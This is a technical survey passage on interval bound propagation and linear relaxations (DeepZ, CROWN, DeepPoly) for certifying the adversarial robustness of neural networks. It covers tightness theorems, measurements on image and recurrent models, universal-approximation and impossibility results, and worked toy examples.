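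For a combined matrix with d rows and d columns, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free to choose, or 19 of 100 with ten inputs and ten outputs. In a poster on the same work, Mao and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4). The product of its four entries is negative (−24), so no two-layer network without zero weights can compute it and also have exact IBP boxes. A network with zero weights can. If the second layer just copies each hidden unit to one output, every input has only one path with nonzero weights to each output, and IBP is exact whatever the signs are.

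### Tightness around a particular input

Calculating the smallest box is generally intractable for a ReLU network, but it becomes easy if the input box is small enough. Unless the number entering some ReLU is exactly zero, a sufficiently small change leaves every ReLU on or off, as it was. The network is then linear within the box, and the formulas above apply once we delete the units that are off. Mao and colleagues call the resulting ratio local tightness. For output i, it is

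τᵢ = (row sum i of |W_L D_{L−1}W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁|) / (row sum i of |W_L|D_{L−1}|W_{L−1}| ⋯ D₁|W₁|)

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.

Local tightness depends on the input. Around (0.25, 0), both hidden units of the toy network are on and τ is 1/2. Around (0, 0.25), only h1 is on, so no terms can cancel and τ is 1. At (0, 0), both ReLUs receive zero and the formula doesn't apply, but comparing the intervals directly gives 1/2.

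Mao and colleagues checked this approximation against exact values for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained one version with IBP and another on adversarial examples found by PGD, both at ε = 0.05. The average relative error was at most 0.5% up to that radius and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. The approximation works because few ReLUs are unstable in the settings researchers usually study; Mao and colleagues put the share at about 1%.

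### Tightness before training

Training normally starts from random weights. For a two-layer linear network with d hidden units and independent, normally distributed weights centred on zero, Mao and colleagues derived the tightness exactly:

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2))

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. For large d, the formula is close to √(π/(2d)). τ is the ratio of the two average widths, which can differ from the average of the individual ratios. With 500 hidden units, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP box is typically about 18 times as wide as necessary.

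The square root appears because an input reaches an output through d paths whose contributions are as likely to be negative as positive. Most of them cancel, so the size of their sum grows only like √d. IBP instead adds up their absolute values, and that total grows like d. Making all the initial weights smaller doesn't help, since τ doesn't depend on their scale.

Two layers of the orthogonal network studied by Krukowski and colleagues have the same tightness, √(π/(2n)). The formula also holds, with k in place of n, for another network that Mao and colleagues analysed, a linear one that compresses a very long input into k numbers along random directions and then expands it again. Its IBP box grows by a factor of about 2k/π, and the smallest box by about √(2k/π). With k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8.

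Depth is worse than width. For a linear network with L layers and at least d units in every hidden layer, Mao and colleagues proved that

τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half the number of layers, rounded down. With six layers and 500 units in each hidden layer, τ is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018. The actual value may be much lower. The formula for orthogonal layers of the same size gives about 0.0000006.

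ReLUs slightly reduce the loss of tightness. About half of them are off at random initialization, which removes half the paths. This has the same effect as halving the width, which raises τ by a factor of √2. Mao and colleagues proved this factor for very wide two-layer networks. In simulations with digit images, they measured 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, against a predicted 1.414. In a seven-layer convolutional network, τ also declined gradually with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

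Mao and colleagues have since formalised all of these results and their proofs in Lean.

### How loose are the boxes in trained networks?

Results for random weights might not hold for trained ones, so Mao and colleagues measured local tightness in four-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two of the training methods did not rely on IBP bounds: PGD adversarial training and COLT, a certified training method that uses tighter bounds.

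| Training method | Training ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | τ | Approximate excess width of the IBP box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | 1,000 times |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | 140 times |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 110 times |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 18 times |

These boxes are loose even though all four networks were trained for robustness. A network can still be robust when its τ is low. For example, COLT has a τ of 0.009, but its published certified accuracy at 2/255 is 60.7%. Training on IBP bounds greatly raises τ but lowers accuracy.

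Nurlanov and colleagues found an average certified radius of 0.0002% of the cap after ordinary training. Such a network may have small true radii, and IBP's loose bounds certify only a small part of them. The average alone doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the low figure.

Comparing IBP with an exact solver would show how loose IBP's bounds are, but this is hard to do for ordinary networks. Gowal and colleagues tried to verify an adversarially trained network that classifies handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, PGD attacks caused errors on only 1.34% of the test images, but the solver could not prove any useful upper limit on the error rate within the time limit. There is therefore no exact result to compare with IBP's for this network.

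Gowal and colleagues completed the comparison only for networks trained with IBP, where the two methods nearly agree. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, IBP gave an upper limit of 55.88% on the error rate, and the solver reduced it to 49.98%. In the other six settings, the difference was at most 1.75 percentage points. These figures are weak evidence about other networks, and Gowal and colleagues describe IBP as often loose for arbitrary ones. They also drew the boxes for a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. Early in training, the box was much larger than the region filled by the sampled outputs, but it tightened as training on the IBP bounds continued.

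Krukowski and colleagues measured output widths directly, including for networks with ordinary training. They chose points near the boundary between two classes, mostly by mixing images from different classes, and surrounded each point with a box. They compared the IBP interval for the class probabilities with the range they observed at 1,000 random points in the box. Even at moderate perturbation sizes, the IBP interval often ran from 0 to 1. IBP overestimated the observed range most in networks trained without it.

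Random points rarely hit the extremes of a box with hundreds of dimensions, so the sampled ranges are probably too narrow, and comparing IBP with them alone would exaggerate how loose its bounds are. Krukowski and colleagues also used affine arithmetic, which tracks how values depend on the input, to compute bounds guaranteed to contain the true range. In the medium and large networks for handwritten digits, these bounds were close to the sampled ranges and far narrower than the IBP intervals, so most of the difference between the IBP intervals and the sampled ranges is due to IBP.

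### Does the loss grow with the length of a text?

A recurrent model updates its state after every token. If IBP loosened the bounds at every update, the looseness could compound over time as it does over layers. Xie and Alanwar found that whether this happens depends on how the model updates its state.

The ratio R measures looseness. Its numerator is how far the IBP lower bound on the margin falls when the text changes slightly, and its denominator is the largest fall in the margin itself, estimated from the margin's slopes. R is at least 1 for very small changes, and 1/R plays the same role as τ. The recurrent models were all small, with two layers and a width of 64, and classified film reviews.

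In Mamba and similar models, an update scales each entry of the state separately and adds a new term. It doesn't rotate or mix the entries, so the update itself does not cause wrapping in the interval bounds. Xie and Alanwar placed neutral text before each review and compared lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens. Across ten such models without certified training, the median R changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06.

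But the boxes were very loose at every length, with R between 508 and 178,000. This looseness comes from the calculations within each token, which produce the numbers that the update uses. Xie and Alanwar have no theorem that predicts such a flat pattern for their two-layer models, so longer or larger models might behave differently.

Other models use complex numbers for the state, and each update both shrinks an entry and rotates it in a plane. Rotation brings back the problem of the tilted square. For example, if an update rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks all distances to 0.85 of their previous size, enclosing the tilted square in an upright box increases the width by a factor of √2. The box therefore becomes 0.85 × 1.41, or about 1.2, times as wide, even though the set of possible states shrinks.

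Xie and Alanwar worked through this example with a new input between −ε and ε at each step. The true state always stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But the half-width of the IBP box after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps and grows without limit.

The trained models behaved the same way. In two models with a complex state, R averaged 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ for the reviews alone. With 1,024 or more tokens of text in front, the bounds for almost every review exceeded the largest number the computer could store. Xie and Alanwar then repeated the calculation with the same weights and reviews but enclosed each complex number in a disc, which keeps its shape when rotated. R stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, so most of the earlier loss came from the shape of the enclosure.

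LSTM and GRU models, two older designs, pass the whole state through matrices with positive and negative weights and use gates to control what to keep. Xie and Alanwar changed one token in the input to these models and measured how the certified radius varied with the token's distance from the end of the text. Within 16 steps, the median radius fell to at most 0.00012 of its value for the last token. From 128 steps on, IBP certified nothing. In the Mamba models, by contrast, the radius was 10 to 18 times larger at a distance of 1,024 tokens than at one token, because distant tokens affect the answer less.

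For the median review, the effect of a small change shrank as the LSTM and GRU models read more tokens, while the interval calculation magnified it roughly 1.2 to 2.3 times per token. The boxes stopped growing after a few dozen tokens, but by then they were too wide to be useful. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that R would also grow tenfold with the length of the preceding text, but it didn't.

They also constructed an LSTM with two hidden units in which a smaller ε gives a proportionally smaller range of true states. But for every positive ε, the IBP box eventually reaches a width of at least 0.94. An LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so this width is nearly half the possible range.

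### An extra loss for Euclidean perturbations

All of these losses occur even when the permitted inputs form a box. Some threat models limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The permitted inputs then form a ball, which IBP has to enclose in a box before the first layer.

The smallest box containing a Euclidean ball of radius ρ extends ρ from the centre in each direction, so in n dimensions its corners are √n·ρ from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the farthest permitted input. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, identify this factor of √n as one reason methods that work well for box-shaped perturbations struggle with Euclidean ones.

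We can avoid this loss at the first layer by computing its intervals directly from the ball, which makes them exact. Over the ball, a weighted sum of the inputs changes by at most ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Over the box, it changes by up to ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is √n times as much if all the weights have the same size.

But enclosing the results in a box causes the same problem at the next layer. For the toy network, the true Euclidean radius is also 1/2, because the nearest tie is at (0.5, 0). Enclosing the permitted disc in a square at the start gives a certified radius of 1/4, as before. With exact intervals for the first layer, each hidden unit is at most √2·ρ and the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2√2·ρ, which certifies a radius of about 0.354.

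The true radius is still √2 times the certified one, which equals √n for n = 2. The first layer turns the disc into a larger disc, and IBP then encloses that disc in a square whose corners are √2 times as far from the center as the disc's edge.

In general, a layer stretches a ball into an ellipsoid. According to Chiu and colleagues, if the ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinate axes, the factor is the square root of the sum of the squared half-axes, divided by the longest half-axis. With half-axes of 3 and 4, the corners of the box are 5 from the centre and the furthest point of the ellipse is 4 away, so the factor is 5/4, or 1.25. The factor is close to 1 if one axis is much longer than all the others together, and it is √n if all n axes are equal.

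## Are there classifiers that boxes cannot certify?

The losses so far belong to particular networks. Two networks can compute the same function, though, and IBP may be loose for one and exact for the other. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate this with a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Here are two ways to compute it:

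- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], IBP bounds the first by 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. In the second, the inner ReLU gives [0, 2], subtracting from 1 gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], the exact range.

A failed certificate may therefore be due to the choice of weights, even if the function itself is robust. Every robust classifier has some network that IBP can certify, if a small error is acceptable. But if the certificate has to reach all the way to the class boundary, even a task with three data points can be impossible.

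### A network with nearly exact boxes always exists

Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any error δ > 0. Baader and colleagues proved that there is a ReLU network with the following property for every box B in the region, where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B:

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval of the network on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

The same network works for all boxes. If the box is a single point, the statement becomes the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network stays within δ of f everywhere.

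The toy network's lowest margin in the box is 1 − 2ε, so its true radius is 1/2, but IBP certifies only 1/4. With δ = 0.02, the theorem guarantees that another network has almost the same margin everywhere and an IBP lower bound of at least 1 − 2ε − 0.02. IBP therefore certifies that network for every ε below 0.49.

The proof builds the network in four steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice contributes nothing where f is below it and its full height where f is above it, so the slices add up to f.
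2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For a box on the grid, build a "bump", a small network that equals 1 on the box and drops to 0 before the next grid points.
4. For each slice, add up bumps for grid boxes on which f lies above the slice, and clip the total at 1.

Clipping keeps the boxes tight. If f is well above a slice throughout the input box, one bump covers the whole box, and IBP gives exactly 1 for that bump. Other bumps may overlap the box only partly, and their intervals can be as wide as [0, 1]. The intervals might then add up to [1, 7], which clipping reduces to [1, 1]. If f is well below the slice, IBP gives exactly 0 for every bump. At most two slices near the bottom of the true range and two near the top can cause an error, so the error is at most δ at each end.

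Baader and colleagues illustrate the result for f(x) = −x³ + 3x with five slices and δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], the function ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP gives [−2, 1.2]. The interval misses the values of f above 1.2 because IBP bounds the outputs of the network, which only approximates f.

So for any accurate network, there is another that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete method can certify the original. But the theorem puts no useful limit on the size of that other network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a grid with ten cells along each axis would need 10^3,072 cells. Baader and colleagues prove only that such a network exists and offer no method for training one.

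### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to "squashable" activations in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). A network can use such an activation to build a function that never decreases and levels off at a different value on each side. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape. ReLU produces it when nested, since ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and is flat elsewhere. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise so steep that it resembles a step, and the difference of two shifted steps is a bump. For ReLU networks, this construction needs fewer units than the original, but its size is still exponential.

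Wang and colleagues then asked whether a cleverer construction could be fast. They studied the problem of finding both ends of a network's output range to within δ, when its inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial because 1/2 is always a close enough answer for both ends. For any smaller δ, they proved that the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP.

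The jump in difficulty at an error of 1/2 comes from 3-SAT, the problem also used to prove that exact verification is NP-complete. A network that encodes a 3-SAT formula has a maximum output close to 1 if the formula has a solution and close to 0 if it doesn't, so any estimate of that maximum with an error safely below 1/2 determines whether a solution exists.

Suppose someone had a fast way to convert any network into one with nearly exact boxes. They could convert the puzzle's network, run IBP once on the whole input region, and tell from the output bounds whether the puzzle has a solution. This would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, so no such conversion exists unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any other fast bounding method.

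This is a worst-case result about converting a given network. Training is easier in one respect, because it can produce any function that classifies the data well rather than having to reproduce a particular one.

### On a real computer the match can be exact

Both theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, which breaks parts of the original proof. For example, Baader and colleagues use a small network that computes the minimum of two numbers from their sum and difference. If one number is 1 and the other is too small to change 1 when added or subtracted, the computer returns 0 instead of the small number.

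Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, found a construction that works with rounding, and their theorem is stronger than the ones for real numbers. For any function rounded to the computer's number format, even a discontinuous one, some network has IBP intervals that are exactly right on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. The result covers ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh. It also covers networks with no activation function, because rounding errors make a chain of additions and multiplications nonlinear.

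So if a classifier is robust at some radius around a set of inputs, a network exists that makes the same predictions on those inputs and that IBP certifies at the same radius. Again the network can be extremely large, because the construction uses a separate part for every box in certain sets of inputs. A single 32-bit input can take about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1, which gives up to about 2 × 10^18 intervals.

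### Three points that boxes cannot fully certify

With real numbers, exactness is sometimes impossible. Mirman and colleagues give a task with three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 belongs to the positive class. The network classifies each point by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest radius all three can have is 1. They call a classifier completely provable if IBP certifies every point at every radius below 1.

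A robust classifier for this task is 1 − |x|, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its true radius is 1 at all three points. At that radius the three input intervals meet at −1 and 1:

| Input interval | True output range | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| L = [−3, −1] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |
| M = [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| R = [1, 3] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |

On L and R only one ReLU is on, and IBP is exact. On M each ReLU ranges over [0, 1], and IBP allows both to equal 1 at once. For an interval [−ε, ε] the IBP lower bound is 1 − 2ε, so IBP certifies the middle point only up to radius 1/2. Mirman and colleagues show a robust network on which IBP does worse for the same three intervals, giving [−1, 1] for each.

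Better weights bring the certified radius close to 1. Let s(z) be a ramp that rises from 0 at z = −w to 1 at z = w and is flat elsewhere, built from two nested ReLUs so that IBP is exact for it. The network

2s(x + 1) − 2s(x − 1) − 1

switches from negative to positive around x = −1 and back around x = 1. For w up to 1, IBP certifies the outer points up to 1 and the middle point up to 1 − w/2. With w = 0.02, that is 0.99. A radius of 1 would require w = 0, but then the ramp would be a jump, and a ReLU network is continuous.

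Mirman and colleagues proved that no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape can close this last gap. A completely provable classifier would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output at both −1 and 1 would be 0. They showed that whenever a network gives the same output at two inputs, the bounds IBP computes for some interval strictly between those inputs include that output. IBP therefore cannot rule out 0 on some interval strictly inside (−1, 1), so it fails at a radius below 1.

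The proof starts at an operation in the network that gives the two inputs the same value. If it is an addition, one of the two numbers being added is higher for the first input by exactly as much as the other is lower. The midpoint of the two pairs has the same sum, so a smaller box that reaches only the midpoint also contains that value. If the operation is a ReLU that turns both values into 0, it also turns everything between them into 0. The rest of the proof shows that a slightly smaller input interval is enough to produce the smaller box.

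For 1 − |x|, the hidden values are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), also gives an output of 0. IBP's box of hidden values contains this midpoint once the input interval contains [−1/2, 1/2].

According to Mirman and colleagues, the theorem extends to other bounded activations that never decrease, but not to activations like the absolute value. A network with |x| as a single unit can compute 1 − |x| with exact interval bounds. In their preliminary experiments, however, activations like this made neither training nor certification easier.

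### With one hidden layer, even a smaller radius can fail

Networks with a single hidden layer have a more serious limit. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart on a line, alternate their labels, and require outputs of exactly −1 and 1 at the points. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (2/α is rounded up). That is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 points for α = 0.1.

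The output has to rise and fall by 2 alternately, so its average slope alternates between 1 and −1. With one hidden layer, the slope changes only where a ReLU switches on or off. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for every larger x, and one that switches on as x decreases stays on for every smaller x. The slopes of the active ReLUs therefore accumulate towards the ends of the line. They largely cancel in the network, but IBP adds their absolute values. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, this total exceeds 2/α at one of the end points, and the IBP interval there includes 0.

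A second hidden layer removes this limit. The clipped ramps from the three-point task need two layers, and each one is exactly flat away from its own class boundary. Adding one ramp per boundary gives a network that IBP certifies at a radius of at least 1 − w/2 for any number of points.

For any labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues construct a network with one hidden layer that is robust, though not necessarily certifiable, up to half the smallest gap. The journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), calls it a paradox that every dataset has a robust classifier while some simple datasets have no provably robust one.

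### Why both results hold, and what they mean for images

Unlike the negative theorem, the positive theorem allows an error δ. Near a class boundary, the output is close to 0, so an error of δ can leave its sign undetermined. For the function 1 − |x|, the lowest output at radius ε is 1 − ε, so a network with error δ can be certified for every ε below 1 − δ. For each radius below 1, we can choose a network with a small enough error to be certified, but no single network can be certified for all of them.

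This limit doesn't apply to floating-point networks because their inputs come from a finite set of numbers. The output can be negative at one number and positive at the next without being 0 in between.

Image benchmarks measure certification at one fixed radius, such as 8/255. If the boxes of that radius around a finite set of images never touch a box from another class, then each class has a continuous function that equals 1 on its own boxes and 0 on all the others. Approximating these functions with δ = 1/4 gives a network whose correct score is at least 3/4 on each box and whose other scores are at most 1/4, and IBP certifies every image in the set.

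Mirman and colleagues' use of their theorem to explain the low certified accuracy of real classifiers seems doubtful, because the theorem rules out only certificates that reach all the way to the boundary. Hwang and colleagues report a large gap on CIFAR-10, where the best accuracy is over 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for provably robust ones. Network size, the difficulty of training, and performance on new images are more plausible causes of this gap, and none of the existence theorems addresses them.

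### Which functions can tighter bounds handle exactly?

Methods that track more than a box can be exact for more functions. A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU by straight lines; DeepPoly uses one below and one above. The triangle relaxation uses two lower bounds, 0 and the input itself, which makes it the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs in a layer together.

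Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which continuous, piecewise linear functions have some network for which a method is exact on every box. For functions of one input, the answers were:

| Method | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
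| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP handles functions that never decrease, because a network can build them from clipped ramps that all increase, so no terms cancel. It fails on |x|, which is convex, for the same reason it fails on the three-point task.

The triangle relaxation solves the three-point task completely. For x in [−ε, ε], its upper lines are (x + ε)/2 for ReLU(x) and (ε − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). These lines add up to ε, so the lower bound on 1 − |x| is 1 − ε, which is the exact minimum.

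A tighter method is also exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function with ten kinks needs a ReLU at each kink, and each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 1,024 resulting networks, while a version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower line is exact for only one network of a similar form.

With two inputs, every method that treats ReLUs one at a time fails to give exact bounds even for a simple function, max(x, y). The obvious network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this bound is 3/2, but the true maximum is 1. By contrast, the interval rule for max pooling gives the exact range of max(x, y) on any box.

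No other network for max(x, y) avoids the problem. Baader and colleagues take a region around a point where x = y, small enough that every ReLU either switches exactly at the line x = y or doesn't switch at all. They show that the network can be simplified there to a linear part plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), without loosening the bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the obvious one, y + ReLU(x − y).

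Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a multi-neuron relaxation can handle this case. It bounds ReLU(x − y) jointly with y, which adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y and makes the upper bound on the maximum exactly 1.

They also proved that every continuous, piecewise linear function has a network for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact, but only on one chosen input region. The network in the proof clips its output at the function's exact minimum and maximum on that region, so whoever builds it must already know those values. Clipping can also make IBP exact on a single region. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) computes max(x, y), and its IBP interval is exactly [0, 1]. On smaller boxes, the interval can be loose.

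For a network with fixed weights, even this strongest relaxation can be wrong by any amount. In an example from Mao and colleagues, two hidden values are never negative, and whenever their sum exceeds 1, one of them is 0 and the other is at most 2. The next layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the network can reach. But a convex enclosure that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

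## How much do linear bounds recover?

IBP certifies the toy network only up to half its true radius because a box doesn't record how the hidden values depend on the input. Linear bounds keep some of this dependence by writing each hidden value as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bounded error, so terms of opposite sign can cancel before the final minimum. This raises the toy network's certified radius from 1/4 to 1/3.

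In a network with only affine layers, linear bounds are exact. After the 20 reflecting layers that reduced IBP's certified radius to 1/1024, the weighted sum for z1 is x1 again, so the certified radius equals the true radius of 1. In other networks, the remaining looseness comes from activation functions, which no weighted sum can reproduce exactly.

### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns called noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The toy network's inputs are x1 = εe₁ and x2 = εe₂, so its first layer gives:

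- z1 = x1 + x2 = εe₁ + εe₂
- z2 = x1 − x2 = εe₁ − εe₂

Each of these ranges over [−2ε, 2ε], as in IBP. But the same e₂ appears in both expressions with opposite signs, so it cancels when we add them, and the sum is 2εe₁.

A zonotope is the set of points that several such expressions can reach together. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. The diamond from the toy network's first layer is a zonotope, so it doesn't need a larger shape to enclose it.

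An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented a verifier called DeepZ that encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines. If the input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, both lines have slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line meets the graph at both ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin. Among the parallelograms they considered, this one has the smallest area. The output is

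h = λz + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −lu / (2(u − l))

The new noise symbol e_new covers every position between the two lines. In the toy network, λ is 1/2 and μ is ε/2 for both hidden units, which gives:

- h1 = z1/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₃
- h2 = z2/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₄
- h1 + h2 = εe₁ + ε + (ε/2)e₃ + (ε/2)e₄

The sum lies in [−ε, 3ε], so the margin is at least 1 − 3ε and at most 1 + ε. The lower bound is positive for every ε below 1/3.

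This interval is 4ε wide, the same width as the IBP interval [1 − 4ε, 1]. It certifies a larger radius only because its lower bound is higher.

DeepZ takes longer as ε grows, because more ReLUs become unstable and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. Singh and colleagues tested it on the first 100 test images of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden units and certified training, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the images at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. For a similarly trained network with 34,688 units, the share fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 37% at ε = 0.3, and the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds.

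### What affine arithmetic gains over IBP, and what doubletons cost

In the comparison by Krukowski and colleagues, affine arithmetic gave much narrower output ranges than IBP. They also tested doubleton arithmetic, which comes from computing guaranteed solutions of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of the form

{x + Cr + Qq}

Here x is a centre, C and Q are matrices, and the lists r and q range over boxes. Cr holds the linear dependence on the input, and Qq holds the accumulated errors in coordinates that can be rotated relative to the usual axes. Affine layers multiply x, C and Q by the layer's weights, with no loss. At a ReLU, the old and new errors have to fit into a single box again, but that box can be rotated to keep the excess small.

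Doubletons gave nearly the same output ranges as affine arithmetic. But they require multiplying full matrices, and the computation grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer's width. They were orders of magnitude slower on large networks, and even a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 took unacceptably long. Krukowski and colleagues therefore recommend affine arithmetic. Its advantage over IBP shrank as they trained the networks with IBP at larger ε.

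Their comparison may understate what affine arithmetic can do. Their ReLU rule has an adjustable parameter, and the value they recommend puts the two parallel lines further apart than in DeepZ. For the toy network, the upper line becomes z/4 + 1.5ε. The upper bound on h1 + h2 is then 3.5ε, which gives a certified radius of 2/7 (about 0.286) instead of 1/3.

Krukowski and colleagues also control rounding errors throughout. DeepZ did this in 2018 by replacing each coefficient with a small interval and rounding its ends outwards, although Krukowski and colleagues believe their method is the first to do so.

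### Working backwards from the margin

Affine arithmetic works forward from the input, whereas CROWN and DeepPoly start at the margin and work back to the input, which is called back-substitution. They also allow the upper and lower lines for a ReLU to have different slopes.

For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], the lines are:

- upper line: h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- lower line: h ≥ αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

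The upper line is the one DeepZ uses. It is the best choice because any other straight line that stays above the ReLU on the whole interval lies on or above it. No single lower slope is best across the interval, because a line that is higher for positive z is lower for negative z.

A lower bound on the margin then takes four steps:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
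2. Replace each output by a line. An output with a positive weight needs its lower line, and one with a negative weight needs its upper line.
3. Write the inputs to those ReLUs as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and add up the terms for each output. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Take the minimum over the input box. For an expression c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + d, this is its value at the centre of the box minus ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

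In the toy network, both hidden units have a weight of −1 in the margin, so both need their upper lines. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper line is z/2 + ε, and

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε

The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3ε, so the certified radius is again 1/3. At ε = 0.3, this bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds, while IBP fails with a lower bound of −0.2.

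Changing the lower slopes can't improve this result because the calculation doesn't use the lower lines, and the upper lines can't be lowered. The remaining gap up to 1/2 arises because the two upper lines are never both exact at the inputs that determine the bound. At the corner (ε, ε), for instance, z1 = 2ε and the line for h1 is exact, but z2 = 0, where the line allows h2 = ε and the true value is 0.

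*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN and proved that this procedure is sound for any activation that has a line above and a line below it. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, is the special case in which both lines for a ReLU have the same slope. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines, and Singh and colleagues found it as precise as Fast-Lin and up to 2.5 times as fast. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each unit, which increased the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues computed a certificate for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

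Singh, Gehr and colleagues used abstract interpretation to develop DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). DeepPoly combines linear constraints with an interval for each unit, and they also used it to prove robustness to image rotations. Later work, such as *Beta-CROWN* (2021), treats CROWN and DeepPoly as one baseline.

### Why the direction matters

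A network with two hidden layers shows what working backwards adds. The input is (0, 1) and ε = 2, so x1 lies in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. The layers are:

- z1 = 2x1 + x2 and z2 = −3x1 + 4x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- p = 4h1 − 2h2 and q = 2h1 + h2
- margin = 50 − 2·ReLU(p) + ReLU(q)

The smallest margin in the box is 17, at (2, 1.5), so the network is robust throughout the box. IBP gives the intervals [−5, 7] for z1, [−10, 18] for z2, [−36, 28] for p and [0, 32] for q. Its lower bound on the margin is 50 − 56 + 0 = −6, which is too low to prove robustness.

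For back-substitution we can use the same intervals. Since q is never negative, ReLU(q) = q. The upper line for ReLU(p) is 0.4375p + 15.75. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ 18.5 − 0.875p + q = 18.5 − 1.5·h1 + 2.75·h2

The weight of −1.5 for h1 is the sum of −3.5 from p and 2 from q. The positive effect of h1 through q cancels most of its negative effect through p. With the upper line for h1 and a lower slope of 0 for h2, the final bound is 8, so the proof succeeds.

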